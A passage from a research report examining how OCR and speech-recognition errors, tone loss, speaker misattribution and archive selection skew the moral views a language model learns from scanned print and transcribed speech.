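OCR software has to find the lines on a page, put them in order and recognise the letters. Newspapers are especially hard because they pack narrow columns between advertisements and ornamental headings. For *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) processed about 1.5 million pages from Boston Public Library and found that conventional OCR programs often failed to detect the columns. A program that misses the columns can read straight across the page and join a line of a sermon to a line of a shipping notice.

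Worn type and faded ink make letters ambiguous. Eighteenth-century printers also used the long s, which looks so much like an f that software may read "sin" as "fin". Words break at the ends of lines, so Luo and colleagues had to rejoin split words such as "im-possible" before training TypewriterLM. Running heads, the titles repeated at the top of each page, end up in the middle of sentences once the pages are joined. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) removes running heads and page numbers from Harvard's scanned books.

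Levine and colleagues show how a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* looked after OCR:

| Printed text | OCR output |
|---|---|
| wore peaked hats like those of the Munchkins | wore^peaked hats like tho%^f ,^0 Munchkins |
| we are surely getting near the Emerald City | we._are^4ureLy. getting near the Emerald Cit4 |

Errors like these are easy to spot, but Kocur found a less visible kind when he tried to correct 20 short passages of old Polish print by hand. In eleven of them, only 0.68 percent of the characters were wrong. He could not correct the other nine because the software had mixed the lines of two columns or dropped part of the text. Each line could look normal by itself, so a filter that searches for odd characters would miss the damage. With only 20 passages, the true share of passages with such damage could easily be a quarter or two thirds, but the 0.68 percent error rate describes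 only the legible part of the corpus.

### Less learned from each page

To measure how OCR errors affect training, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and compared their average performance on 63 evaluations at a given amount of computation. Models trained on conventional OCR text reached 30 percent of the "learning efficiency" of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning, which finds and replaces typical error patterns, raised this to about 70 percent. Levine and colleagues do not explain how they turned the scores into percentages, so the figures do not show how much extra text or computation would make up for the errors.

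This is good evidence of dilution, meaning that a model learns less from each page. But the benchmarks cover language understanding, numeracy and knowledge, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with questions about norms. Dilution probably affects some norms more than others. A rule that thousands of manuals repeat can survive a lot of bad scanning, whereas an objection that appears in only a few pamphlets might disappear.

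Errors could also make it harder for a prompt to bring out the archive's norms. In the invented example about married women's paid work, the period phrasing was 20 times more likely in the archive than on the web, and the model condemned such work in 46 percent of its answers. If OCR misreads the phrase half the time, the phrase becomes only 10 times more likely in the archive, and the model condemns such work in 34 percent of its answers. The real effect would probably be smaller, since a model can often recognise a misspelt phrase.

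### Changed words and names

Some scanning errors change a text's meaning. Suppose a manual says, "It is not right to strike a servant", and the software reads a worn "t" as a "w". The scanned text becomes, "It is now right to strike a servant." On a page of 3,000 characters, that mistake adds only 0.03 percentage points to the character error rate, the usual measure of OCR quality.

A spelling check would not find a scanning error that turns one valid word into another. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, acknowledges that none of its cleaning rules detects such errors. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on about 10,000 lines of historical English print, and a substantial share of both systems' errors were real words. The study did not count how many of these errors reversed a judgement in the text.

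Names pose a similar problem, because an error rate gives a wrong letter in a name the same weight as any other wrong letter. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026) shows that the ranking of OCR systems depends on the criterion. Several systems that often got names and dates wrong did much better when the researchers allowed for small errors, so a model trained on their output might still learn whom a text praises or blames.

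Nobody seems to have measured how scanning errors affect the norms a language model learns. Scattered errors that reverse a sentence's meaning probably matter little, since thousands of intact sentences outweigh them. In Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems, random errors had less influence than a consistent false rule. Errors that repeatedly change the same words in the same way would be more worrying.

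Scanning errors already make it harder to search old text for moral content. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes a search of old deeds from Santa Clara County, California, for racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from a property. Because OCR errors can hide the racial terms from a keyword search, the researchers also fine-tuned a language model to find the clauses. A developer who used a word list to remove racist pages from an archive would likewise miss pages where OCR had misspelt the listed words.

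### Measuring bias in misread newspapers

In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023), Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues studied writing about race and gender in Caribbean newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries. They used Tesseract, a conventional OCR program, to convert the scans to text, then corrected simple errors and trained word embeddings on the result.

To test whether the embeddings could handle the remaining errors, they listed 110 common misspellings and checked whether the correct word was among each one's five nearest neighbours. It was for 64 percent of the misspellings when they trained on whole words, but for only 37 percent when they split words into pieces, as language models do. The embeddings based on pieces were therefore less tolerant of errors, but they were more stable. Across repeated training runs, the overlap between a word's 20 nearest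 neighbours averaged 0.66, compared with 0.59 for whole words, on a scale where 1 means identical. The result for misspellings may not carry over to large language models, which also use the surrounding sentence to interpret a misspelling.

Borenstein and colleagues also measured which adjectives the newspapers applied to which groups, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a, w) = \log \frac{p(a, w)}{p(a)\,p(w)}$$

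Here $p(a, w)$ is the probability that a description pairs group $a$ with adjective $w$, while $p(a)$ and $p(w)$ are the separate probabilities of the group and the adjective. A positive score means the pair occurs more often than it would by chance. For instance, white men were associated with "brave" and "ingenious", while non-white men were associated with "active" and "tall".

If OCR garbles "ingenious" equally often for every group, the score hardly changes, because $p(a, w)$ and $p(w)$ shrink by the same factor. But OCR might read the word correctly in 90 percent of its uses for white people and only 60 percent of its uses for non-white people, perhaps because more of the latter are in small-type advertisements. If it reads other words equally well for both groups, the difference between the groups' scores shifts by log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. The scanned text would then understate how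 often the newspapers called non-white people "ingenious".

Scanning errors could also have led the researchers to misclassify people by race. They counted a person as non-white if the text referred to that person with a word from a list, and as white otherwise, so a misread keyword could cause a non-white person to be counted as white. Only 8,525 of the 601,468 people they identified counted as non-white, so even a modest number of such mistakes would matter for that group. The study shows that OCR noise complicates the measurement of bias, but it can't show how much the noise changed the scores because it had no corrected version of the newspapers for comparison.

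### Discarded pages

Developers can reduce noise by removing the worst pages, but this changes which texts the model learns from. The amount of text removed depends heavily on the threshold. In every document, Kocur counted suspicious words, such as those with a digit or symbol inside them. Dropping documents in which more than 5 percent of words were suspicious would remove 2.1 percent of the scanned text, and lowering the limit to 3 percent would remove 13.3 percent. He kept these documents, but he had already deleted lines with too few alphabetic words. Those lines contained 52 percent of all the digits, so the corpus has fewer price lists and tables than the original print.

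These figures measure how much text a filter removes, but not which moral views are lost with it. Filters probably remove more text from cheap newspapers with worn type than from well-printed books, which would skew the corpus towards the norms of people who could afford good printing.

Filters also make mistakes. *Agaram 2.5B* describes reading 20 documents that its filter had flagged as garbled and 20 that it had not. The filter had flagged some clean documents and missed some garbled ones. The project then applied the filter's score only to books and OCR text, not to its collection of classical works.

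Developers can label noisy text instead of deleting it. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly usable training text, comes with one tool that scores a whole document and another that marks individual tokens as likely errors. Lowry-Duda and colleagues score each paragraph by how well a small language model predicts it and let users decide which paragraphs to keep. But a scoring model trained mostly on modern text could give a perfectly scanned paragraph a bad score because its prose is old.

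Better OCR would save more of these pages. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) reports that one system made 84 percent fewer errors on 19th-century Gothic type after training on similar pages.

### Fluent errors

Vision-language models, which generate text from images, often read old pages more accurately than conventional OCR. They use language patterns learned in training to fill in words that are unclear in the image. In an example from Cargnelutti and colleagues, the conventional OCR program Tesseract read part of a damaged advertisement as "Ste age Revs s may he found", while a vision-language model read it as "Storage-Rooms may be found". Filling in unclear words this way can also lead a model to write plausible text that was never on the page.

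Levine and colleagues found that such models tend to insert modern facts into old texts. For a vintage model this is temporal leakage, and it can affect even correctly dated pages. Levine and colleagues don't report how often this happens, and recent benchmarks mostly describe similar errors without counting them.

In the test by Vesalainen and colleagues, a vision-language model got 0.60 percent of characters wrong, compared with 1.05 percent for a dedicated OCR system. But it modernised some spellings, changing "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ". It sometimes changed the meaning too, replacing "rigorously enforced" with "merely enforced".

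*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 text-recognition set-ups on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best vision-language model had a median character error rate of 1.72 percent, compared with 5.74 percent for the best conventional system. But the vision-language models added names to lists of people and replaced some people and countries with others, often where the print was perfectly legible. Historians use these archives to investigate human rights abuses, so a wrong name could implicate an innocent person.

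*Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested 12 models, now dated, on 18th-century Russian books and counted insertions of letters from the wrong period. The models often inserted letters that Peter the Great's reforms had already abolished, although Levchenko had expected them to modernise the text. GPT-4o did this in 59 percent of files. The models evidently followed learned patterns of old Russian instead of what was printed, which made the text look older than it was.

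Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested this reliance on expectation. They made images of Greek and Arabic text with altered letters, so that a faithful transcription would contain nonsense words. The median increase in character error rate was 11 to 42 percentage points for the five vision-language models and 3 to 6 points for the two conventional systems. The vision-language models may have been changing the nonsense words back into real ones, although unfamiliar letter sequences may also be harder for them to read. Changing the word order added less than 2 points.

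This last result makes it less likely that these models rewrite whole sentences to suit modern attitudes. But a model could still modernise a sentence by changing a single word, such as "savages" to "natives". None of these benchmarks counts such changes. A test would need human transcriptions of a few hundred morally loaded sentences and a record of whether the errors made the judgements milder or harsher. If most errors went in the same direction, they would be the consistent kind that is most likely to influence a model.

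Using a language model to correct OCR text carries a similar risk. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), correction made every system's output worse overall, and once changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports improvements on historical newspapers, with character error rates as low as 1.53 percent, although smaller models tended to add text. The effect seems to depend on the language. In Karamolegkou and colleagues' study, correction improved four of seven systems for Greek but worsened six of seven for Arabic.

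Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, warns that standardising the language of historical documents can erase cultural and historical nuance. It could also affect a language model's answers, because old spellings help the model tell old text from new. If OCR modernises the spelling in a passage where an author gives his opinion of servants, the model has one fewer cue that the opinion is old, and it might repeat it more often when asked a question in modern English.

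## What do speech recognition errors do to the values in a transcript?

Speech recognition software can reverse a value judgment by getting a word wrong, as OCR software can. A transcript can also mislead when every word is right, because it leaves out tone of voice and often doesn't show who was speaking.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually judge a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They compare it with a careful human transcript and count the differences:

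$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software replaced, $D$ the number it dropped, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the human transcript.

The sentence "I would not say that it is wrong to leave" has ten words, so if the software drops one of them, the word error rate (WER) is 10 percent. Dropping "that" keeps the meaning the same, but dropping "not" makes the speaker appear to condemn leaving.

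Current speech recognition systems can drop the word "not". *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a TED talk in which the speaker said "you have not changed the story". One system dropped the "not" and had a word error rate of 8.33 percent for the sentence. Another kept it but added "Uh, well" at the start, and its error rate was twice as high, at 16.67 percent.

Gu and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each transcription error changed the meaning. Its classifications matched the majority of five human annotators in 92.5 percent of cases. Across seven speech recognition systems, between 31 and 66 percent of the wrong words were part of errors that changed the meaning. The system with the lowest overall error rate did not have the fewest errors of this kind.

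These figures cover every change of meaning, from a wrong date to a reversed verdict. *Beyond WER* (2026), a paper on medical transcription, defines a narrower measure, the share of conversations in which a symptom changes from absent to present or the reverse, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". A developer would learn more about a training corpus from a similar count of reversed moral verdicts than from WER, but nobody seems to have made one.

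As with scanning errors, the main worry is errors that mostly shift the values in a transcript in the same direction. Transcripts lose the speaker's voice, which is a likely source of such errors.

### Tone, pauses and laughter

Sarcastic speakers usually express disapproval in approving words. When the tone disappears, criticism therefore turns into praise more often than praise turns into criticism.

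Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much information the tone adds. They used mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\text{MI}(Y; X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

One paper measured how much a program's uncertainty about whether a sentence is sarcastic falls when it receives either the audio or the text. For lines from television comedies, the audio removed over ten times as much uncertainty as the text did. One of the paper's examples, "I really love this place!", could be sincere or sarcastic on the page.

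The ratio probably exaggerates the loss. The program received each sentence without the conversation around it. The data contained only 690 lines, so the text version may also have missed clues that it could have learned from more examples.

In *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), adding audio to the text improved current models' sarcasm detection by only 1.0 to 6.8 points on average. Most sarcasm may be clear from the words alone, or the models may make poor use of tone. *CLASH* (2026) supports the second explanation for one model, Qwen3-Omni, which relied more on the words than on how people said them.

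Pauses show how firmly someone holds a view. If a man is asked whether he would report his brother to the police, and he hesitates for four seconds before saying "Um, yes, I would," a transcript may contain only "Yes, I would." Whisper has no setting for keeping "um" and "uh". A user can prompt it to keep them, but according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), this often makes it add words that nobody spoke. Whisper's laughter tags don't show who laughed or whether they were laughing with the speaker or at him.

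### Overlapping and misattributed speech

People often object while someone else is still talking. In *Who Spoke What When?*, Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on conversations, counting a word as wrong if the system assigned it to the wrong speaker. In office meetings recorded with one distant microphone, the best system had an error rate of 29 percent where speech overlapped and 8 percent elsewhere. VibeVoice, which is built on a language model, had rates of 44 and 14 percent.

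When people talked over each other, VibeVoice often transcribed only the dominant speaker. Suppose an uncle rants about immigrants at dinner while his niece says, "That's not true." The transcript might contain only the rant, as if nobody at the table had objected. The same error can remove a listener's "mm-hm", and with it a sign of agreement. Most podcasts should have fewer of these errors, since hosts usually sit close to their microphones and take turns.

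Missing speaker labels affect far more podcasts. Litterer and colleagues left about 730,000 of their transcripts without any. If monologues are as common among these as in the labelled episodes, about 460,000 of them are conversations that don't mark where the speaker changes.

Software that labels speakers makes mistakes too, especially with short remarks. *Decoding disparities*, a study of nurses talking with patients at home, reports that one Amazon system had a word error rate of 86 percent for remarks under five words and 37 percent for those over eleven. The main cause was that the system assigned words to the wrong speaker, even when it had recognised them correctly. People often agree or refuse in fewer than five words, so the software can easily attribute a "No, never" to the person who made the suggestion.

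### Masked swearing and tidied grammar

Some captioning services replace swear words with asterisks or a blank. A reader then can't tell whether a speaker called someone a fool or used a racial slur, so the speaker may seem less contemptuous than he was. When a woman repeats a slur to complain about it, the transcript omits the word that explains her anger.

Speech recognition also inserts taboo words that nobody spoke. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) examined transcripts of children's videos and found 330 taboo words in YouTube's transcripts and 386 in Amazon's. Some were harmless, such as "ho" in a video about Santa Claus, but many had not been spoken. A developer who filtered transcripts for bad language might therefore discard a harmless children's story.

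Tawara and colleagues note that systems based on language models often turn speech into fluent, standardised text. *MERLOT* (2021), which trained a model on YouTube videos, did this deliberately by cleaning up the automatic captions with a language model trained only on news articles.

Transcription programs that standardize a speaker's grammar can change what a remark means. In African American English, "he be late" means that he is usually late, so a program that transcribes it as "he is late" turns a complaint about a habit into a remark about one occasion. Standardizing can also remove cues to who was speaking, even when it preserves the meaning. If "don't nobody owe you nothing" becomes "nobody owes you anything", a model may associate the norm with people who write standard English.

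### From mockery to endorsement

Suppose Nina and Paul host a podcast, and Nina has just described a former boss who refused to promote a woman with a baby. She imitates his pompous voice: "A mother belongs at home." Paul replies in the same voice, "Oh, absolutely. She'd only get pregnant again." They laugh, and Nina says, "Exactly."

A transcript without speakers or tone would read, "A mother belongs at home. Oh, absolutely. She'd only get pregnant again. Exactly." Every word is correct, so the word error rate is zero, but the transcript no longer shows that both hosts reject the boss's view.

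| What the transcript includes | Who seems to believe that mothers belong at home |
|---|---|
| Words only | One speaker, who is very sure of it |
| Words and speaker labels | Both hosts |
| Words, labels and a laughter tag | Unclear, since they could be laughing at the boss or at the woman |
| Words, labels and a note that Nina is imitating her boss | The boss |

In print, Nina would probably have put the sentence in quotation marks or added "he said". A model trained on the transcript without those markers practices predicting agreement after the boss's opinion. The story about the promotion might still show that Nina was mocking him, if it appears in the same stretch of training text.

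### Invented text

Speech recognition systems sometimes write whole sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the version of Whisper available in spring 2023 for this problem. The researchers used 13,140 short interview segments, about 40 percent of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the segments through Whisper twice and looked for passages that differed, because invented text tended to change from one run to the next.

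"Careless Whisper" confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. This is probably an undercount, because the method compared two transcripts of each segment and missed inventions that were the same in both. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained something harmful, such as violence, a false relationship or a false claim to authority. In one segment, the speaker described a family in a truck waving and yelling. Whisper added, "That was pretty, extremely barbaric", a moral judgement the speaker never made.

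Invented text appeared in 1.7 percent of transcribed segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from other speakers. Pauses probably explain part of the gap. On average, 41 percent of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15 percent for other speakers, and transcripts of segments with more silence were more likely to contain invented text.

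By December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments. Systems from five competing companies invented nothing comparable on the same segments. But the researchers had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favored its competitors.

Later work found the same problem in systems other than Whisper. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia systems on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Depending on the system, 21 to 44 percent of the clips produced invented text. The researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Most inventions were stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", but even in the systems with milder errors, GPT-4o mini judged that more than a quarter of the inventions seriously distorted the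 meaning. Some inventions occurred in transcripts with a WER of only about 6 percent.

Other researchers use recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. In a 2025 test cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of the clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88 percent on different clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), and reduced it to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal states. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer systems, including Qwen3-ASR, produced text for 25 to 29 percent of noise-only files.

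Rates of invented text are lower on ordinary speech. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports a rate of 5.7 percent for German speeches in the European Parliament, based on automatic labels. Litterer and colleagues found that invented text was mostly not a problem in their podcast transcripts, and they took steps to reduce it further.

Invented phrases like "thank you" would teach a model little about right and wrong, but invented judgements could matter more, particularly in recordings with long silences, such as testimony from people in distress. The errors can also spread because developers have trained other speech recognition systems on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

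### Unequal accuracy

Speech recognition works better for some speakers than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so the errors came more from pronunciation than from vocabulary or grammar.

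The averages understate the difference in usable text. At least half the words were wrong in 23 percent of the black speakers' recordings, compared with 1.6 percent of the white speakers'. If a developer started with equal numbers of recordings from each group and removed these transcripts, black speakers' share would fall from 50 to 44 percent, and their remaining transcripts would still contain more errors than white speakers'.

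Those systems are now old, but newer ones have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. These are the largest gaps in each set, so the gap for a typical minority accent is smaller.

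Grammar also causes errors. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening "test" to "tes'" mostly affected that word. Larger or better-trained versions of the speech recognition systems made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these two features did not consistently shrink.

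If speech recognition makes more errors for some communities, a model trained on the transcripts would get a less accurate record of what those communities approve of and condemn, even if a developer collected the same number of hours of speech from every community. Errors that make a passage unintelligible would reduce those communities' influence on the model, while errors that still read as normal sentences could attribute views to them that they never expressed.

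### Effects on a model's values

Nobody seems to have measured how speech recognition errors affect a language model's values. The closest study is *ASR-Generated Text for Language Model Pre-training Applied to Speech Tasks* (Pelloin, Dary and colleagues, 2022). They transcribed 350,000 hours of French television and radio using a speech recognizer with a word error rate of about 9 to 12 percent on test recordings, then trained small language models on the transcripts.

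A model trained only on these transcripts classified television news by topic slightly better than one trained on written French. It also analysed the grammar of spoken sentences better, though adding full stops for the other model nearly closed that gap. These results suggest that a model can learn a good deal from imperfect transcripts. However, none of the tasks involved moral judgement, and Pelloin and colleagues had no corrected version of the transcripts, so they could not measure the effect of the errors.

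Training on transcripts that lose sarcasm should make a model somewhat more likely to follow a harsh opinion with approval, and dropped interruptions should make it less likely to predict an objection. Sermons and parliamentary speeches should be affected less than comedy podcasts, because they have one main speaker and a clear position. The size of these effects can't be inferred from error rates, because a model can often use the rest of a conversation to work out what a speaker meant.

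Researchers could measure the effects directly by training one copy of a base model on careful human transcripts that mark speakers and tone, training another on raw software transcripts of the same recordings, and asking both the same moral questions. A third copy, trained on the software transcripts with correct speaker labels added, would show how much of any difference came from missing speaker labels.

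The main obstacle is the shortage of careful human transcripts. The collection of African American interviews that Mojarad and Tang used contains about 160 hours, or roughly 1.4 million words at 9,000 words an hour. That might be enough to train an existing model a little further, but it is far too little for pretraining.

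## Whose values are on the record?

Transcription errors distort what people said or wrote, but most people who ever held a moral view left no recording or printed page. A scanned archive can teach a model someone's values only if that person could write, someone published their work, a library kept it, someone scanned it, and the scan passed the developer's filters.

TypewriterCorpus, the training text of TypewriterLM, is a useful example because Luo and colleagues list its sources. Harvard Library's scanned books supply 97.68 percent of its tokens. British Library books supply 1.69 percent, debates in Parliament 0.36 percent, and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, 0.07 percent. The trials contain the words of servants, shopkeepers and pickpockets, many of whom never published anything, but the corpus has about five times as much text from Parliament.

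### Writers and publishers

Around 1840, about a third of grooms and half of brides in England and Wales signed the marriage register with a mark, usually because they could not write their names. In the American South, several states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write.

Being able to write was seldom enough to get into print. In *The Welfare Effect of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation*, Waldfogel (2023) used authors' first names to estimate how many books in the Library of Congress are by women. In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) made a similar estimate for 104,000 works of fiction, mostly from HathiTrust, a digital library shared by research libraries. *The role of gender in scholarly authorship* (2012) covers JSTOR, an archive of academic journals.

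| Collection | Period | Share by women |
|---|---|---|
| Books in the Library of Congress | 19th century | 10% |
| | 1960 | 18% |
| | 2010 | Nearly 40% |
| Fiction, mostly from HathiTrust | About 1850 | About 50% |
| | About 1950 | About 25% |
| Authorships of JSTOR articles | 1665 to 1989 | 15.1% |
| | 1990 to 2012 | 27.2% |

First names are an imperfect guide to gender. George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans, would count as a man. But pseudonyms can't explain a gap as large as the one between fiction and books in general.

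In the middle of the 19th century, women published about as many novels as men. For 1860, *Common Library 1.0* (2019) counts 95 new Victorian novels by women, 90 by men and 37 by writers of unknown sex. Underwood, Bamman and Lee discuss two likely reasons why women's share later fell: men moved into novel-writing as its pay and status rose, and other careers opened to women, whose share of non-fiction grew. A separate sample from *Publishers Weekly*, an American trade magazine, shows at least as steep a fall, so library buying habits did not create it.

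The author's sex also affects whose conduct a novel describes. In books by men, only a quarter to a third of the words that describe characters are about women, while in books by women the split is much closer to even. A model trained mostly on men's novels would therefore get less practice at predicting what women do and how narrators judge them.

A developer who wanted more women's writing in an archive could add Victorian novels, but these would add women's views mainly on the subjects novels cover, such as courtship, money and family. Harvard's collection is much broader. According to *Institutional Books 1.0*, language and literature make up 24 percent of the volumes, law 13 percent, philosophy, psychology and religion 12 percent, and science 11 percent. Law books state more openly than most what people must and must not do, and no American state admitted a woman to the bar before 1869,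 so many of the explicit rules in this collection must come from men.

### Libraries, scanners and filters

Most books published in the 19th century survive somewhere, but not every library bought every book. In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, Riddell and Bassett (2020) measured how much this matters. From complete lists of the novels first published in the British Isles in 1836 and 1838, they took all 94 from 1838 and a random 32 from 1836, then searched four large digital libraries for a scan of each first edition.

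They found scans of 84 percent of the novels. The rate was 95 percent for multivolume novels by men, the more prestigious format, and 68 percent for single-volume novels by women. As a result, a random sample of 200 novels would include about 74 by women if drawn from the scanned novels and about 79 if drawn from all those published.

That loss is small compared with the 10 percent figure for 19th-century books in general. For women, most of the selection evidently happened before scanning began. The British Library, which by law should have received a copy of every new book, had scanned single-volume novels by men and women at similar rates. Riddell and Bassett treat this as weak evidence that scanning teams elsewhere did not discriminate by sex either, which would make libraries' collecting habits the likelier cause of the gap. Their evidence covers only novels from the late 1830s.

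Scanning makes a much bigger difference for newspapers. The British Newspaper Archive, a commercial site, has over 92 million pages and about 150 billion words. *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is less than 20 percent of the newspapers in the British Library. Early scanning projects favoured papers that openly supported the Conservatives or the Liberals over neutral and independent ones, although later phases under other partners moved away from this. A model trained only on the early scans would learn from a larger share of party quarrels than the Victorian press contained.

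TypewriterCorpus avoids that bias by including no newspaper collection, but it therefore loses a cheap, local kind of print in which people who never wrote a book could publish a letter.

The Black press shows how much can depend on what gets scanned. Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's free newspaper site, has 344 African American titles. Howard University's archive has more than 2,000, and in late 2025 the university was still scanning them and aimed to put 60 percent of the collection online. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* found that Black newspapers rarely appear in the reported training data or benchmarks of OCR systems, so developers have had little reason to notice when their software misreads them.

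Some of these newspapers exist as clean text. *Abolitionist Networks* (2021) draws on 19th-century newspapers that people had typed out by hand for the commercial publisher Accessible Archives. They include *Freedom's Journal*, founded in 1827, the earliest known newspaper edited by and for Black Americans, and the *Provincial Freeman*, whose founder, Mary Ann Shadd, was probably the first Black woman to edit a newspaper in North America. The researchers needed permission to copy the pages, and a developer presumably would too, so old print can be hard to get in bulk even when it is out of copyright.

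The developer makes the last selection. English accounts for only 44 percent of the tokens in Harvard's collection, followed by German with 17 percent and French with 14. TypewriterCorpus includes only English books published by 1913 with an OCR quality score above 92; the collection's average is about 88. About 53 billion of the roughly 106 billion English tokens remain, although the two projects count tokens differently.

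Luo and colleagues also dropped every paragraph under 100 characters to remove OCR fragments. In a novel, the shortest paragraphs are usually speech. If a housemaid answers a gentleman's half-page lecture with "No, sir, I will not," the filter could delete her answer and keep his lecture.

The corpus's compilers describe it as centred on the United States and Britain, with no sources from other English-speaking regions. Writers from elsewhere could still be included if they published in either country, as Naoroji did when a London firm brought out his attack on British rule in India. The same argument printed only in a Bombay newspaper would be left out.

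### Voices on recordings

People who can't write can still be recorded, so speech could bring in people whom print left out. It is hard to tell how far the available collections do this, because recordings seldom come with a catalogue entry for every speaker.

Litterer and colleagues could identify a host or guest by name in only 49 percent of their podcast episodes, and a name is a poor guide to someone's age or race. They cite earlier research that men host a disproportionate share of the top shows. They also found that voices were lowest on average in science, leisure and technology podcasts, which suggests that more of the speakers on those subjects are men. Recorded sermons are probably mostly by men too, since several of the largest churches ordain only men.

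Popular guests also get counted many times. One of them, the writer Matt Ridley, appeared in 21 episodes of a corpus that covers two months. A collection of a million episodes therefore has far fewer than a million independent opinions. It also has only English-language podcasts.

The openly licensed videos in the Common Pile are even more concentrated. Kandpal and colleagues took an average of roughly 235 hours from each channel, or about two million words. Each channel's owner also had to choose an open licence over YouTube's standard one. Teachers, public bodies and campaigners probably do this more often than people who film their families.

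Election results give a rough idea of who speaks in parliamentary debates. Women won fewer than 5 percent of the seats in the House of Commons at every general election before 1987. The Common Pile's Commons debates begin in 1918, so almost all the speakers are men for nearly seventy years of the record.

No one seems to have counted speakers by sex, race, age and country in any large collection of podcasts, radio or television intended for training language models. In broadcasting, presenters usually introduce their guests, so names and job titles would be enough for a first estimate. Even a balanced set of speakers would not produce balanced transcripts, because speech recognition makes more errors with some accents than others.

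### Compared with the web

Web text also skews toward English. English makes up about 50 to 60 percent of web content, but it supplied about 93 percent of the training data for GPT-3 and 90 percent for Llama 2, according to figures collected in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). Both models are old, and developers who want a multilingual model now include more text in other languages.

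Nayeem and Rafiei also compiled 1,813 pairs of words that differ between American and British English, such as "color" and "colour", and compared how often each form appears. American spellings account for 75 percent of the spelling variants in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 73 percent in Wikipedia. American forms were more common than British ones in all six pretraining collections they examined and in all 21 datasets for post-training.

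Spelling counts show which written standard dominates, but they are only indirect evidence about people or values. An engineer in Manila who writes "color" adds to the American count, and a conservative and a socialist in Ohio spell the word the same way.

Figures on who writes the web are much patchier. *How we do things with words* (2019) describes the users of Reddit, a large discussion site, as skewed towards young white men. Quality filters then select from what people have written. Olmo 3's filter selects for plain-language explanations, so it probably favours people who explain things in standard prose over people who argue in dialect.

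Replacing some of this text with other sources would shift influence between groups:

| New text | Groups that would gain | Groups that would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Old books | Clergymen, lawyers and scholars; some women novelists | Women writing today, young people, openly gay people |
| Old newspapers | Editors, politicians and their letter-writing readers | Much the same groups |
| Podcasts and open video | Preachers, presenters and frequent guests | Deaf people who sign, people with speech disorders, anonymous writers |
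| Private conversation | Manual workers, small children, old people who never post online, speakers of languages with little writing | People who live alone, anonymous writers |

(These are judgements from the evidence above, and nobody has measured the shifts.)

Anonymous writing can record values that people won't express aloud. A gay teenager in a strict household, for example, may write on a forum what he would never say to his family or on a recording. Training a model on transcribed speech instead of writing would leave out his views while keeping his parents'.

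Transcripts of private conversation would help represent the groups most likely to be missing from the web, but developers can't get that kind of speech in bulk. Podcasts are a weak substitute because people who run a show usually have a website too, and frequent guests are often promoting a book. Training on podcasts would let a model learn how such people talk, but it would add fewer new people than the number of hours suggests.

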